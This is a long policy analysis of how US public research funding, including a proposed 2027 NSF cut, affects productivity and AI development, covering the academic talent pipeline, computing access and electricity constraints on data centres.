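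Congress sometimes changes research budgets because of the economy, which makes the effects of those changes hard to measure. In 2009, for example, it raised NIH funding as part of a stimulus package, and a simple comparison could wrongly credit the recovery to medical research. Fieldhouse and Mertens therefore read budget documents, committee reports, speeches and newspapers to find the motive for each of 257 large changes. They set aside 46 that Congress had made for short-term economic reasons. The rest had causes such as the Soviet launch of Sputnik, President Nixon's war on cancer and the long-term spending caps of 2011. They then tracked the economy for 15 years after each change, allowing for earlier trends in productivity and for the share prices of innovative industries, which reflect what investors already expected.

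Increases in civilian research budgets had no visible effect on total factor productivity for several years. Productivity then rose slowly, and the gain was statistically significant from about the eighth year to the fifteenth. An increase that added 1% to the government's stock of research eventually raised productivity by about 0.2%. The stock is the sum of past spending, less about 16% a year as old results become obsolete. Part of the gain came from additional schools, roads and power systems that state and local governments built in the same years. Without it, the effect was about 0.11%.

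The government's research stock has averaged about 6% of GDP, so adding 1% to it costs about 0.06% of GDP and raises output by 0.11% of GDP every year. Each dollar therefore yields about $1.80 a year, a return of 180%. Different versions of the calculation give returns from 140% to 210%. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes economic estimates for Congress, puts the return on public infrastructure at 12.4%. Infrastructure lasts longer, so a fairer comparison adds up all future benefits, discounted at 7% a year. On that basis, a dollar of research produces $7.43 and a dollar of infrastructure about $1.20.

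Their estimates of the effect of defence research range from −0.13% to 0.20%, so they could not tell whether it helps. Secrecy may slow the spread of results, and a larger share of defence money goes to developing products such as weapons. Enrico Moretti and two colleagues found gains from defence research across rich countries, but Clancy points out in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* that their figures may include some of the benefits of civilian research, because the two kinds of spending tend to rise together. The question matters for AI because the Pentagon paid for much of the field's early work.

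The method's two main weaknesses are that it relies on one country over about 70 years and that the largest changes in civilian budgets were NASA's during the space race. Excluding NASA hardly changes the central estimate but makes it much less certain, and one version can't rule out a return of zero. Clancy notes that Sputnik may also have shown Congress that space technology was ready for investment. If so, the estimates would overstate the return on ordinary research. In a separate study of the space race, Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley found that NASA's research contracts increased manufacturing output, but by about as much as other kinds of government spending do.

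Two studies using different data support a high return on public research. In one, the economist Arnaud Dyèvre used patents to match companies with the agencies doing related research. According to Clancy, Dyèvre found that a 1% increase in government research raised companies' productivity by about 0.024% after five years. Clancy calculates that this is roughly consistent with each dollar of government research producing several dollars of output.

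*The Public Origins of American Innovation* (Gazzani, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) sorts over seven million patents by who paid for the research and who owned the result. Patents with public funding and private owners, such as the Stanford patent behind Google's search engine, made up 2% of the total but accounted for about 20% of the medium-term fluctuations in productivity and GDP. Because these are fluctuations around the trend, the figure does not mean that the patents produced a fifth of American growth. Among federal agencies, NIH and NSF had the strongest links to later growth, and the defence department had a weaker one. Start-ups had an advantage over older companies only when they had public funding. These are correlations, though the economists adjust for business conditions and other research spending.

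### How long the effects take

| Effect | When it appeared | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Junior researchers leave | Within about a year of a late grant | Tham and colleagues |
| More narrow patents, fewer highly cited papers | Second or third year after a cut | Babina and colleagues |
| Fewer people at new high-tech companies | Grows over at least five years | Babina and colleagues |
| Productivity of related companies | After about five years | Dyèvre |
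| Number of science and engineering doctorates | Seven to ten years | Fieldhouse and Mertens |
| National productivity | Eight to 15 years | Fieldhouse and Mertens |

The last two delays may be shorter for a cut. About two-thirds of the budget changes in Fieldhouse and Mertens's data were increases, and agencies spent the new money slowly, with spending peaking after about six years. A university can stop admitting doctoral students much faster than it can build a laboratory. Even so, the savings from a cut appear at once, and the government that made it will have left office before anyone can measure the effect on productivity.

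### When DARPA cut university computer science

Supporters of public research often cite one earlier cut because it directly affected computer science. DARPA's funding for university computing research fell 43%, from $214 million in fiscal 2001 to $123 million in 2004, while its total spending on computing rose from $546 million to $583 million, according to the Computing Research Association's post *Must Read* (2005). The agency told the Senate that classified work had grown, that one programme had moved from research to building supercomputers, and that research on intelligent software had matured and was ready for use. *DARPA Comes Down to Earth* (2005) adds that DARPA was relying more on corporate research.

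The real fall in DARPA's funding was probably smaller. IEEE Spectrum's *U.S. Defense Dollars for Computer Science Plunge* (2006) reported that, with subcontracts and classified work included, the total fell 25%, from $215 million in 2002 to $161 million in 2004. NSF's computing budget doubled between 1999 and 2005, to nearly $500 million, so the two agencies together were probably giving universities more money after the cut than before it. But the number of applicants grew faster. NSF had funded 30% to 35% of computing proposals in earlier years, but funded 16% in 2004. Its grants, typically $150,000 or less, were also too small to support the large teams that DARPA had paid for.

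David Patterson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wanted to use machine learning to make large computer systems more reliable. DARPA and NSF turned him down. Google, Microsoft and Sun Microsystems then each agreed to pay his laboratory $500,000 a year for five years and let it publish its results freely. The laboratory's students developed Spark, a widely used program for processing very large datasets, and some of them went on to found the software company Databricks. Companies had replaced public money and got open research, much as Kealey would predict. But the three sponsors' $1.5 million a year was less than 2% of what DARPA had withdrawn. Peter Freeman, who ran NSF's computing directorate, told IEEE Spectrum that industry money was scarce beyond a few universities such as MIT and Stanford.

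DARPA's director, Anthony Tether, denied that the agency had given up on long-term research. *Computing Research Gains Congressional Focus* (Harsha, 2005) reports that he told a House hearing that computer science now received money through projects that combined several fields. His defense had some merit, since DARPA's race for driverless cars, which a Stanford team won in 2005, led fairly directly to Google's self-driving cars.

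DARPA was wrong about intelligent software, however. The breakthrough in deep learning came from Toronto in 2012, eight years after the cut. Yet the United States kept its lead. Google bought the Toronto group's company within months, and American firms dominated the internet, smartphones and cloud computing over the following decade.

This case can't settle whether cuts to public research reduce innovation, though people on both sides can cite it. Nobody knows what the missing projects would have produced if DARPA had kept paying for them. NSF's growth hid part of the effect, the cut was small relative to the whole field, and American universities could still recruit students from around the world. If the cut delayed a useful idea by a few years, nobody would have noticed.

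### What a $1.75 billion cut might cost

The House Appropriations Committee voted 32 to 28 in May 2026 to cut NSF's budget for fiscal 2027 by about $1.75 billion, or 20% (O'Toole, *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY27 Spending Bill With NSF Cut*). We can use Fieldhouse and Mertens's results to roughly estimate the resulting loss.

The simplest calculation assumes that all $1.75 billion would have paid for research with an average return of 171%, the preferred estimate, and that nobody else replaces the money. It also assumes that research loses 16% of its value a year and that a dollar next year is worth 7% less than a dollar today. A one-year cut then costs 1.75 × 1.71 ÷ (0.07 + 0.16), or about $13 billion in present value. If Congress repeats the cut every year, the research stock eventually shrinks by $10.9 billion (1.75 ÷ 0.16), and the country loses 171% of that, or $18.7 billion,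 in output each year.

The first assumption is doubtful because, according to AAU, NSF's main research account would lose only $736 million, and the other $1 billion would come from the rest of the agency. The return might also be lower. Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen estimated in 2013 that companies' own research returns about 55% to society, and a sceptic could reasonably use that figure.

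| Spending that counts as research | Return | Cost of a one-year cut, in today's value | Annual cost in the long run if the cut is permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.75 billion | 210% | $16.0 billion | $23.0 billion |
| $1.75 billion | 171% | $13.0 billion | $18.7 billion |
| $1.75 billion | 140% | $10.7 billion | $15.3 billion |
| $736 million | 171% | $5.5 billion | $7.9 billion |
| $736 million | 55% | $1.8 billion | $2.5 billion |

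The formula also assumes the benefits begin at once. An eight-year delay, which is closer to the historical pattern, would lower the $13 billion to about $7.6 billion. If other funders also replaced a third of the money, the figure would fall to about $5 billion.

Even in the bottom row, the country loses more than twice what the government saves. The effect on the federal budget is less clear. At a 171% return, research pays for itself if the government collects at least nine cents in tax from each extra dollar of output. It normally collects about 17 cents. At a 55% return, it would need to collect 29 cents, so the cut would save the Treasury money but make the country poorer.

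The $18.7 billion is about 0.06% of US GDP, far too little to see in the national accounts. Ignacio González and two colleagues at American University calculated in 2025 that cutting all public research by 25% would eventually reduce GDP by 3.8%, about as much as the 2008 financial crisis did. Fieldhouse and Mertens's figure of 0.11% implies a fall of about 3% for the same cut. The two estimates are fairly close, but they are not independent evidence, and both assume that a relationship found in smaller budget changes would hold for a cut of that size. *The Social Returns to Public R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2026) estimated that spending everything the CHIPS and Science Act authorised would raise productivity by 0.2% to 0.4% after seven years or more.

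Economists measure these effects in output and productivity, not AI capability, and no one has estimated how many months of AI progress a billion dollars of NSF funding buys.

### How far to trust the estimates

The average return on past research may overstate the loss from a cut, because agencies will cut the worst proposals first if reviewers can recognise good ones. Fieldhouse and Mertens partly avoid this problem by measuring what happened when budgets changed instead of dividing all the benefits by all the spending. But they warn that their results describe the whole period since the Second World War and that future returns may differ. Nobody knows whether the return has risen or fallen overall. Ideas have become harder to find since the 1960s, which would lower it. Government research has also shrunk relative to the economy, which would raise it if the most valuable projects still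 go unfunded.

The shortage of data on computer science is a more serious gap. The publications in the university study are biomedical, the near-miss studies come mostly from NIH, and the national figures are heavily influenced by rocket programs. Computer scientists publish faster than biologists and need no clinical trials, so the damage from a cut could appear sooner. They also have more companies to turn to for support, so the damage could be smaller. NSF's strong results in the patent data give some support for applying the estimates to AI, but NSF also funds many other fields.

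Journals also prefer studies that find an effect. In 2016, Mehmet Ugur and colleagues combined dozens of studies of research and productivity in companies and industries, and found positive returns that were smaller and more varied than earlier reviews had suggested. But Fieldhouse and Mertens published a 630-page appendix with their reasons for classifying each budget change, and they get similar results when they include every change. Journals have also published studies that found small effects, such as Jacob and Lefgren's. Publication bias probably makes the returns look higher than they are, but it would have to account for more than four-fifths of the 171% to bring the benefit of a dollar of research down to its cost.

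In 2018 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) wrote that studies of research and growth had produced widely varying results, and that economists had not settled how public spending affects private research. In 2025 it estimated that each dollar of civilian research yields $7.60 of output, close to Fieldhouse and Mertens's estimate. Agarwal's *New Research Suggests Returns on Federal Investments in R&D Are Much Higher* describes a paper in which Theresa Gullo and three colleagues argue that CBO's estimates may be too low because its framework treats research like any other investment and so may miss some of its benefits.

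Kealey's more basic objection is that companies would replace public money if the government withdrew it. He relies partly on a 2003 OECD report on growth in rich countries, which found that research by businesses, not public bodies, accounted for the link between research and growth. The OECD's data combined defence with civilian research and may not have allowed for the long delays found in the later American studies.

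More direct evidence shows that other funders partly replace lost federal money. In Babina and colleagues' study, federal money made up about 80% of the average researcher's funding, so a 28% fall in federal money would have reduced total funding by about 22% if nothing had replaced it. Total funding fell by 14%, which suggests that other funders replaced roughly a third of the loss. In fields that already received some company money, private funding rose by 29%, though that estimate is only weakly significant. Fieldhouse and Mertens found no replacement in the national figures. When civilian research budgets rose, companies increased their own research by up to 20 cents for each public dollar.

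Replacement money also tends to pay for different work. Basic research gets about 34 cents of each federal dollar for civilian research but only six cents of each private research dollar. Kealey could reply that a one-year dip gives companies little reason to change their plans, and that they would do more if the government stopped funding research permanently. History partly supports him, since business research has grown enormously while federal research has shrunk relative to the economy. But productivity growth slowed over the same decades, from about 2% a year before 1970 to 0.9% in the 2010s, though research budgets explain only part of the slowdown. None of these studies covers a field in which private investors outspend the government as heavily as they do in American AI. In that field, companies could probably replace most of the public money for research they want to use, but much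 less of the money for other research.

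## Whether leading AI companies still depend on universities

A company that builds frontier models can depend on universities for the methods its engineers use, for the training of the researchers it hires, or for both. It could invent all its own methods and still recruit every inventor from a doctoral programme.

### Who paid for the methods

Supporters of public research often say that American public money built the foundations of modern AI. CSIS, for instance, cites the first AI program in the 1950s and the first chatbot in the 1960s. The military paid for most of both, although CSIS credits agencies such as NSF and the National Institutes of Health. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote the Logic Theorist, usually called the first AI program, largely at RAND, a think tank that worked for the US Air Force. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote the chatbot ELIZA at MIT on a project that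 DARPA supported. Neither program is a direct ancestor of today's models, because both followed rules that people had written and today's models learn from data.

The funding of the real ancestors was more mixed. One of them was backpropagation, in which the training program measures the error in a neural network's prediction, then works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each parameter contributed, so that it can adjust each one slightly. A Finnish student, Seppo Linnainmaa, had published the underlying mathematics in 1970, but the method became popular through a report by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985). They credited funding from the US Office of Naval Research, through its programme on personnel and training, and from the System Development Foundation, a private charity whose money came from the sale of a defence software company. The navy also paid for the follow-up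 work at Carnegie Mellon described in *Experiments on learning by back propagation* (Plaut, Nowlan and Hinton, 1986).

Geoffrey Hinton moved to the University of Toronto in 1987, partly because he disliked relying on military money. While there, he published *Connectionist Learning Procedures*, a long survey of the field. Canadian public funders supported him for two decades when most AI researchers thought neural networks were a dead end. In 2012 he and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, built AlexNet, which won an image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. This win led companies to invest in neural networks.

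AlexNet needed a very large collection of labelled pictures and a cheap way to do the arithmetic. The pictures came from ImageNet, which Fei-Fei Li began at Princeton and continued at Stanford. Li has recalled that federal reviewers rejected her grant applications. Her 2009 paper lists Microsoft and Google as her own funders, though NSF supported a co-author and the dictionary of English words used to organise ImageNet.

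Krizhevsky did the arithmetic on two Nvidia graphics cards made for video games. Programmers once had to rewrite other calculations as drawing tasks to run them on such cards. In 2004 Ian Buck and colleagues at Stanford published a programming language that made this unnecessary. DARPA, the energy department and several chip companies, including Nvidia, paid for the work. Nvidia then hired Buck and spent its own money turning the idea into CUDA, the software most AI developers still rely on.

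Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, now helps companies teach models to follow instructions and solve long problems. Andrew Barto and his student Richard Sutton developed much of it at the University of Massachusetts from the late 1970s. The US Air Force funded the work because one of its scientists, Harry Klopf, suspected that individual brain cells seek rewards. Such ideas spread quickly among academics, and by September 1986 another of Barto's students, Charles Anderson (1986), had tested backpropagation against the Massachusetts group's own algorithms on the same tasks.

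Google introduced the transformer in 2017 and paid for the work itself. Its central mechanism, attention, lets a model weigh how much other words matter to the one it is processing. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced attention for translation at the University of Montreal in 2014, mainly with Canadian public money.

| Component | Where | Main funders |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation for neural networks | UC San Diego and Carnegie Mellon, 1985–86 | US Navy, private foundation |
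| Reinforcement learning | University of Massachusetts, from the late 1970s | US Air Force |
| Programmable graphics chips | Stanford, 2004; Nvidia, 2007 | DARPA, energy department, chip companies |
| ImageNet | Princeton and Stanford, 2009 | Microsoft, Google, some NSF money |
| AlexNet | Toronto, 2012 | Canadian public funders |
| Attention | Montreal, 2014 | Canadian public funders |
| Transformer | Google, 2017 | Google |

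Public money therefore paid for much of the early work, but a good deal of it was Canadian, and most of the American money came from the armed forces. This history supports public research in general, and patient funding in particular, more than it supports NSF's budget. The navy, the air force and Canada all paid for work on neural networks or reinforcement learning long before any company could sell them. However, acknowledgements show only who paid, not whether someone else would have.

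### What companies and universities produce now

Epoch AI listed 95 notable models for 2025. Companies built 87 of them alone and five with universities, universities built one alone, and other organisations built two. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba released 42 between them, according to Stanford HAI. In the early 2010s, by contrast, university laboratories developed about 65% of large machine-learning models, according to *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 爱范儿 about AI "hollowing out" universities.

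Universities still produce most AI publications, 68% in 2024 against 11% for companies. Among the 100 most-cited AI papers of each year, the number that companies wrote alone fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. Google staff contributed to seven of the 2024 papers, so at least one had authors from outside industry. The fall partly reflects secrecy, and developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code. Companies that publish little can still read academic research.

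Leading AI companies use recent university research. In 2022, Stanford researchers published FlashAttention, which computes attention while moving far less data inside the chip, and developers of large models adopted it widely. Another Stanford group published direct preference optimisation in 2023, a simpler way to train a model on people's choices between two answers, and Meta used it for Llama 3. Berkeley students wrote vLLM, a popular program for running models cheaply. These inventions make large models cheaper or easier to build or run, and their inventors needed only modest computing power to test them. Academics can rarely test ideas that work only at the largest scale, and much of the recent progress may have come from such ideas. Because the leading companies no longer describe their methods in detail, outsiders cannot tell how much they still use university research.

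### Who pays for AI papers

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch et al., 2025) provides the most direct evidence on funding. It uses acknowledgements to sort 49,811 papers from ten leading conferences between 1998 and 2022 by funder.

| Funding named in the paper | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public or non-profit only | 25,190 | 44 | 171 |
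| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 304 |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 49 |

Public bodies and charities paid for about half the papers and companies for about a tenth. The company share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020 and fell to 9% in 2022, perhaps because companies began to post their reports online instead of submitting them to conferences.

Company-funded papers received about twice as many citations as publicly funded ones at the median, which is a fairer comparison than the one Gnewuch and Ruas emphasise. They report that 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of publicly funded ones, but their method exaggerates the gap. They divided each group's h-index (the largest number h such that h papers have at least h citations each) by its number of papers. An h-index usually grows with roughly the square root of the number of papers, so a smaller group gets a higher ratio.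 A random fifth of the publicly funded papers would probably score about 8%.

Even that doesn't show that company money makes papers better, since companies choose whom to fund. The correlation between funding type and citations was 0.13. Gnewuch and Ruas treat this as explaining 13% of the variation, but the correct figure is the square of the correlation, less than 2%. They also describe company-funded work as insular because it cites other company-funded work more than average. By their measure, publicly funded and unfunded papers had an even stronger tendency to cite their own groups.

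The sample omits NeurIPS, the biggest AI conference, because the database did not cover it, and ends in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. Company researchers have no reason to acknowledge a grant from their own employer, so many company papers are probably in the "none" row. The study is a reasonable guide to who funds academic AI but a poor measure of how much research companies do.

### Where the staff trained

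There is little public evidence on where AI companies' staff earned their degrees. Briefly's *Where OpenAI employees went to college* describes a chart, based on online professional profiles, in which Stanford ranks first by a wide margin, followed by Berkeley, MIT and Carnegie Mellon. Sánchez Baquedano's *OpenAI talent pipelines flow from universities* (2025) reports another data company's list of OpenAI's ten main sources of staff, all of which are American universities. Charts like these usually count salespeople and lawyers along with researchers, and they favour large universities close to San Francisco. DeepSeek, whose authors mostly trained in China, shows that a strong laboratory needs good universities but not necessarily American ones.

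The movement of researchers into companies is much better documented. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked publication records to American employers' payroll records and followed 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021. The share working outside universities rose from 48% to 68% by 2019. About 2.2% of academic AI researchers left for industry each year in the early 2010s, and the rate rose to 3.4% by the end of the period. About 70% of those who left were still in industry five years later.

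New AI PhDs have also shifted toward industry. In 2011, about 41% took jobs in industry and 42% in universities. By 2022, the figures were 71% and 20%, according to the Stanford numbers that 爱范儿 cites.

Pay is part of the explanation. Between 2001 and 2021, earnings for the top 1% of AI researchers in industry rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million, in 2015 dollars, while earnings for the top 1% in universities rose from $301,000 to $392,000. The typical gain from moving to industry is smaller. Akcigit and colleagues compared researchers who moved to industry with others of the same age and field who moved between universities. Three years later, those in industry earned 63% more. They also published about 65% fewer papers a year and took out more than six times as many patents, though from a low base. When a professor moves to industry, therefore, the university loses a teacher and most of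 that professor's open research stops.

The payroll records end before ChatGPT's release and include only people who have published, so they miss company engineers who never wrote a paper. Akcigit and colleagues also found that the extra departures after 2017 went to companies at least 20 years old with 1,000 or more employees. OpenAI and Anthropic are too young to be in that group, so the finding is weak evidence about today's market.

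Later evidence consists mostly of names and anecdotes. Sanders and Schneier (2026) mention in *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science* that Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years. The Atlantic counted at least 80 current or former professors at four leading AI companies in 2026. The journalist 张, in *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, summarised a report by The Information that departures had sped up that year. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois joined Meta in July, and Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California went to Google DeepMind on leave in March. Google and Anthropic also hired outside computer science, recruiting three economics professors from Stanford, Chicago and Virginia between May and July, according to a Washington Post article reprinted in Jewish World Review.

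Some professors used to keep a university post while working for a company, which let them go on training students. Fortune (2025) found academics divided over whether companies still allow this as often. The payroll records show that second jobs became more common among AI academics after 2017, but they don't settle what has happened since 2021. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expects most of his colleagues on leave to stay in industry. He would like them to bring what they learn at the companies back to their students. If they don't return, the companies gain researchers now but lose some of the future recruits those professors would have trained. Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, adds that society risks losing the expertise it needs to govern what the companies build.

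### The computing gap

Professors who leave often mention computing before pay, since companies can give each researcher far more chips. *Building the AI-Forward Research University* (Kothari, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an article for the Boston Consulting Group, compares the largest American commitment to academic computing, a $457 million NSF facility at the University of Texas, with what one big cloud company spends "in a matter of weeks". This understates the gap. Fortune reported in October 2026 that the four largest spenders each planned to invest between about $145 billion and $220 billion that year. At those rates, each company would spend $457 million in about a day, while the NSF money has to cover ten years.

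The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives academics time on government and company computers, is the government's main attempt to narrow the gap. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive, but NSF is making it permanent. NSF says that by September the pilot had supported over 800 research projects and had more than 25 private partners. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch 2026), from the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run the new operations centre, reports that NAIRR has reached about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states.

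NSF is giving the operations centre $35 million over five years. The money pays for coordination, a single website and help for users. It doesn't pay for research or for buying computers, according to GrantExec's listing of the grant, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. The computing still depends on what agencies provide and companies donate.

The only estimate of NAIRR's total capacity is about 3.77 exaFLOPS, or 3.77 billion billion calculations a second. *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent*, a blog post by the grant-software company Granted AI, attributes this figure to NSF. It probably refers to the low-precision arithmetic that AI developers use, in which case it equals about 3,800 H100 chips, or about four for each of the 900 teams if shared equally. NAIRR's total is about 0.02% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Meta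 reported using about 31 million chip-hours to train the largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, which would take about eleven months on NAIRR with no other users.

The computing available to academics is enough for most of their work, including the kind that led to FlashAttention, but it leaves professors unable to study frontier models by building them. More public computing would change this only if governments concentrated it. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre built Apertus, an openly available language model that Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* recommends as an example. It is well behind the frontier, but academics can inspect how its makers trained it. NAIRR's roughly $30 million a year is about half of what Meta's reported offer would have paid one person annually. The United States plainly has the money for a larger version of NAIRR,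 though NSF's budget does not.

### A ladder, or a late return

This evidence could mean that companies needed universities to get where they are but can now do without them. Companies build nearly all the important models, employ most of the researchers and own most of the computers. They can also train people themselves. In 2016 Google started a year-long residency that admitted people without doctorates, and Alec Radford, lead author of OpenAI's first GPT paper, has only a bachelor's degree. Stanford HAI reports that fewer than half (42%) of leading AI authors and inventors in the United States hold a doctorate.

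The opposing reading is that companies still depend on universities, but the contribution takes years to appear and comes through the people they hire. John Schulman worked on reinforcement learning as a doctoral student at Berkeley, where defence agencies paid for part of the research. In 2015, the year he helped found OpenAI, his Berkeley group published a method for making training more stable. He and his OpenAI colleagues simplified it in 2017, and OpenAI used the simpler version to train ChatGPT, released in 2022. By then the method looked like OpenAI's own work. A list of who builds notable models would not show the public funding behind it, which had been spent at least seven years earlier.

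The late-return reading explains more of the evidence. Both readings predict that companies would produce most of the models, so the 87 out of 95 doesn't favour either. The hiring figures do favour continued dependence, because companies would not pay so much for professors and new PhDs if they could easily train their own researchers. But companies may be paying more for a university's selection of talented people than for its teaching. In that case, they could perhaps find gifted 22-year-olds more cheaply with an entrance exam and a residency.

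Researchers could separate these possibilities by linking the grant records that Babina and colleagues used to the payroll records of staff at the leading companies, then counting the staff whose training was publicly funded. The Census Bureau would have to agree, and it does not release figures on small groups.

Published author lists are a quicker source of evidence. Zegart and Johnston traced the careers of DeepSeek's authors, and researchers could do the same each year for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, recording each author's degrees and the funding named in their thesis. If the share of core contributors with doctorates fell steadily and progress did not slow, that would support the ladder. To study where ideas come from, researchers could list the techniques in the technical reports of companies that do publish their methods, many of them Chinese, and check whether each technique's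 inventors were at a university when they first published it.

The cuts will provide the strongest evidence, but only after several years, because a student who started a doctorate in autumn 2026 will normally finish in 2031 or 2032. If departments that lost grants send fewer graduates to the leading companies, and those companies fill the places with equally productive people from elsewhere, that will support the view that the companies no longer depend on universities. If instead pay keeps rising while the number of capable applicants falls, the companies were still depending on universities.

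## Whether electricity limits AI, and what public investment can do

Even with enough researchers, a company can't train or run a large model without electricity. Since 2025 the biggest American AI companies have called power their main obstacle. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said late that year that he had chips in storage that he could not plug in. OpenAI urged the White House to aim for 100 GW of new generating capacity a year and warned of an "electron gap" with China. Both companies would gain from faster connections and cheaper power, so their claims need checking against figures from energy agencies and grid operators.

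### How a large site gets connected

A developer planning a 1 GW data centre looks for land near a high-voltage line with spare capacity. It usually buys an option on the land, so it can walk away cheaply if the county or town refuses approval. Few developers choose remote places. In *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the International Energy Agency (IEA), Kauf (2026) counted 21 large AI data centres under construction in the United States, 19 of them within 65 km of a city of at least 100,000 people.

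The developer then negotiates with the local utility over how many megawatts it will get, in which year, and how much it must pay if it uses less. The minimum payment matters because developers often ask several utilities to power the same project and then build in only one place. In Texas, requests from large users rose from 63 GW in December 2024 to more than 230 GW in January 2026, although the state's grid has never supplied more than about 85 GW at once. Ohio's regulators decided in 2025 that new data centres must pay, for up to 12 years, for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they don't use it. The projects waiting for power from the utility AEP Ohio then fell from a total of about 30 GW to 13 GW.

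In the interconnection study that comes next, engineers check that the network can cope on the hottest afternoon. They also simulate losing one line, transformer or power plant at a time to see whether the rest of the network keeps working. AI sites are harder to study than most because thousands of chips start and stop together. The power an AI data centre's servers draw can swing by more than half their rated power within a second, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Engineers may therefore ask for batteries on the site as well as new lines and substations outside it. When a project drops out of the queue, engineers often have to redo the studies of the projects behind it.

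The utility also needs transformers to bring the voltage down, and a few factories build the largest ones to order. Some sites must also wait for a new power plant or transmission line.

| Step | Typical wait | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Site and zoning | Months to two years | Local officials and neighbours |
| Grid connection, including studies and upgrades | Five to ten years in many places | Length of the queue, and the upgrades needed |
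| Large transformers | Two to three years | Factory capacity |
| Gas turbines for a new plant | About five years | Factory capacity |
| New transmission line | Four to eight years in rich countries, often longer across several US states | Permits |

Some of these waits overlap, since a company can order transformers before the study is finished, and the last one to end determines the opening date. Waits also vary by place. In 2024 Dominion Energy, which serves the world's largest cluster of data centres, in northern Virginia, told developers that the biggest sites might wait up to seven years, far longer than construction takes.

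### How much electricity data centres may need

A 1 GW site running at full power all year uses 1 GW × 8,760 hours, or 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh). That is about 0.2% of the roughly 4,100 TWh of electricity America used in 2024. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that data centres use only about half of the grid capacity they reserve, because they keep spare equipment and take some of it offline for maintenance. At that rate, a 1 GW connection supplies about 4.4 TWh a year.

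American data centres used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the national total. Smith and colleagues' central forecast for 2030 is 649 TWh, the amount 74 sites of 1 GW would use running non-stop. They changed one assumption at a time to see which affected the forecast most.

| Scenario for 2030 | Electricity use (TWh) | Share of US total |
|---|---|---|
| Central forecast | 649 | 11.8% |
| 15% fewer AI chips | 578 | 10.5% |
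| 15% more custom chips, such as Google's | 664 | 12.1% |
| AI chips last four years instead of five | 590 | 10.7% |
| Servers that answer users' requests work harder and draw more power when idle | 782 | 14.2% |
| All the low assumptions together | 521 | 9.5% |
| All the high assumptions together | 843 | 15.3% |

The biggest driver is how busy the servers are once people are using the models. Busier servers would raise electricity use by a fifth without requiring any new grid connections. The connections needed depend on how many chips companies install. In the central forecast, data centres need 148 GW of connections by 2030, an increase of about 17 GW a year.

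Smith and colleagues built the forecast from expected chip sales and did not model power shortages, so 649 TWh is what data centres would use if they could get all the electricity they needed. They also assumed that every custom AI chip designed by an American company ends up in the United States, although Google runs some of its chips in Taiwan and the Netherlands. Chip forecasts also change quickly. Since the previous study, the market analysts they rely on have cut their estimates of chip numbers by as much as half but raised their revenue estimates, because companies are buying fewer but more powerful chips.

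Other forecasts are lower. In early 2025 the IEA, using a similar method, forecast about 430 TWh for the United States in 2030, and the industry-funded research institute EPRI gives a range of 390 to 800 TWh. The IEA expects data centres worldwide to go from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030. If Smith and colleagues are right, the United States alone would account for two-thirds of that. The IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* forecasts that American electricity use for all purposes will rise by just over 420 TWh in five years, about the increase the Berkeley forecast implies for data centres alone. Both can be right only if homes, factories and cars together use hardly any more power than now, so the Berkeley figure is probably too high or the IEA's too low.

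### What China builds

China's generating capacity rose 16.1% in 2025 to 3,890 GW, a net increase of about 540 GW, according to official figures in pv magazine's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026). American developers added 53 GW, the most since 2002, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026).

| In 2025 | United States | China |
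|---|---|---|
| Capacity added | 53 GW | About 540 GW |
| Solar | 27 GW | 315 GW |
| Wind | Under 6 GW | 119 GW |
| Batteries | 15 GW, counted in the total | Not counted in the total |
| Growth in electricity use | About 85 TWh (2%) | About 500 TWh (5%) |

The American total leaves out rooftop solar, which the Chinese one includes. Even so, China's electricity use rose in one year by about as much as all the world's data centres consumed.

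Installed capacity is what plants could produce at full power, and wind and solar plants seldom reach it. Wind and solar made up 47.3% of China's capacity at the end of 2025 but only 22% of its output, according to the Chinese government's website, gov.cn. A gigawatt of Chinese wind or solar therefore produced roughly 1.4 TWh in 2025, while a gigawatt of other capacity produced about 4 TWh. At 1.4 TWh per gigawatt, China's 434 GW of new wind and solar will produce about 610 TWh a year. American solar and wind farms usually produce more, about 2 and 3 TWh per gigawatt respectively, so those added in 2025 should produce about 75 TWh a year. China's new wind and solar should thus produce about eight times as much electricity as America's, with 13 times the capacity.

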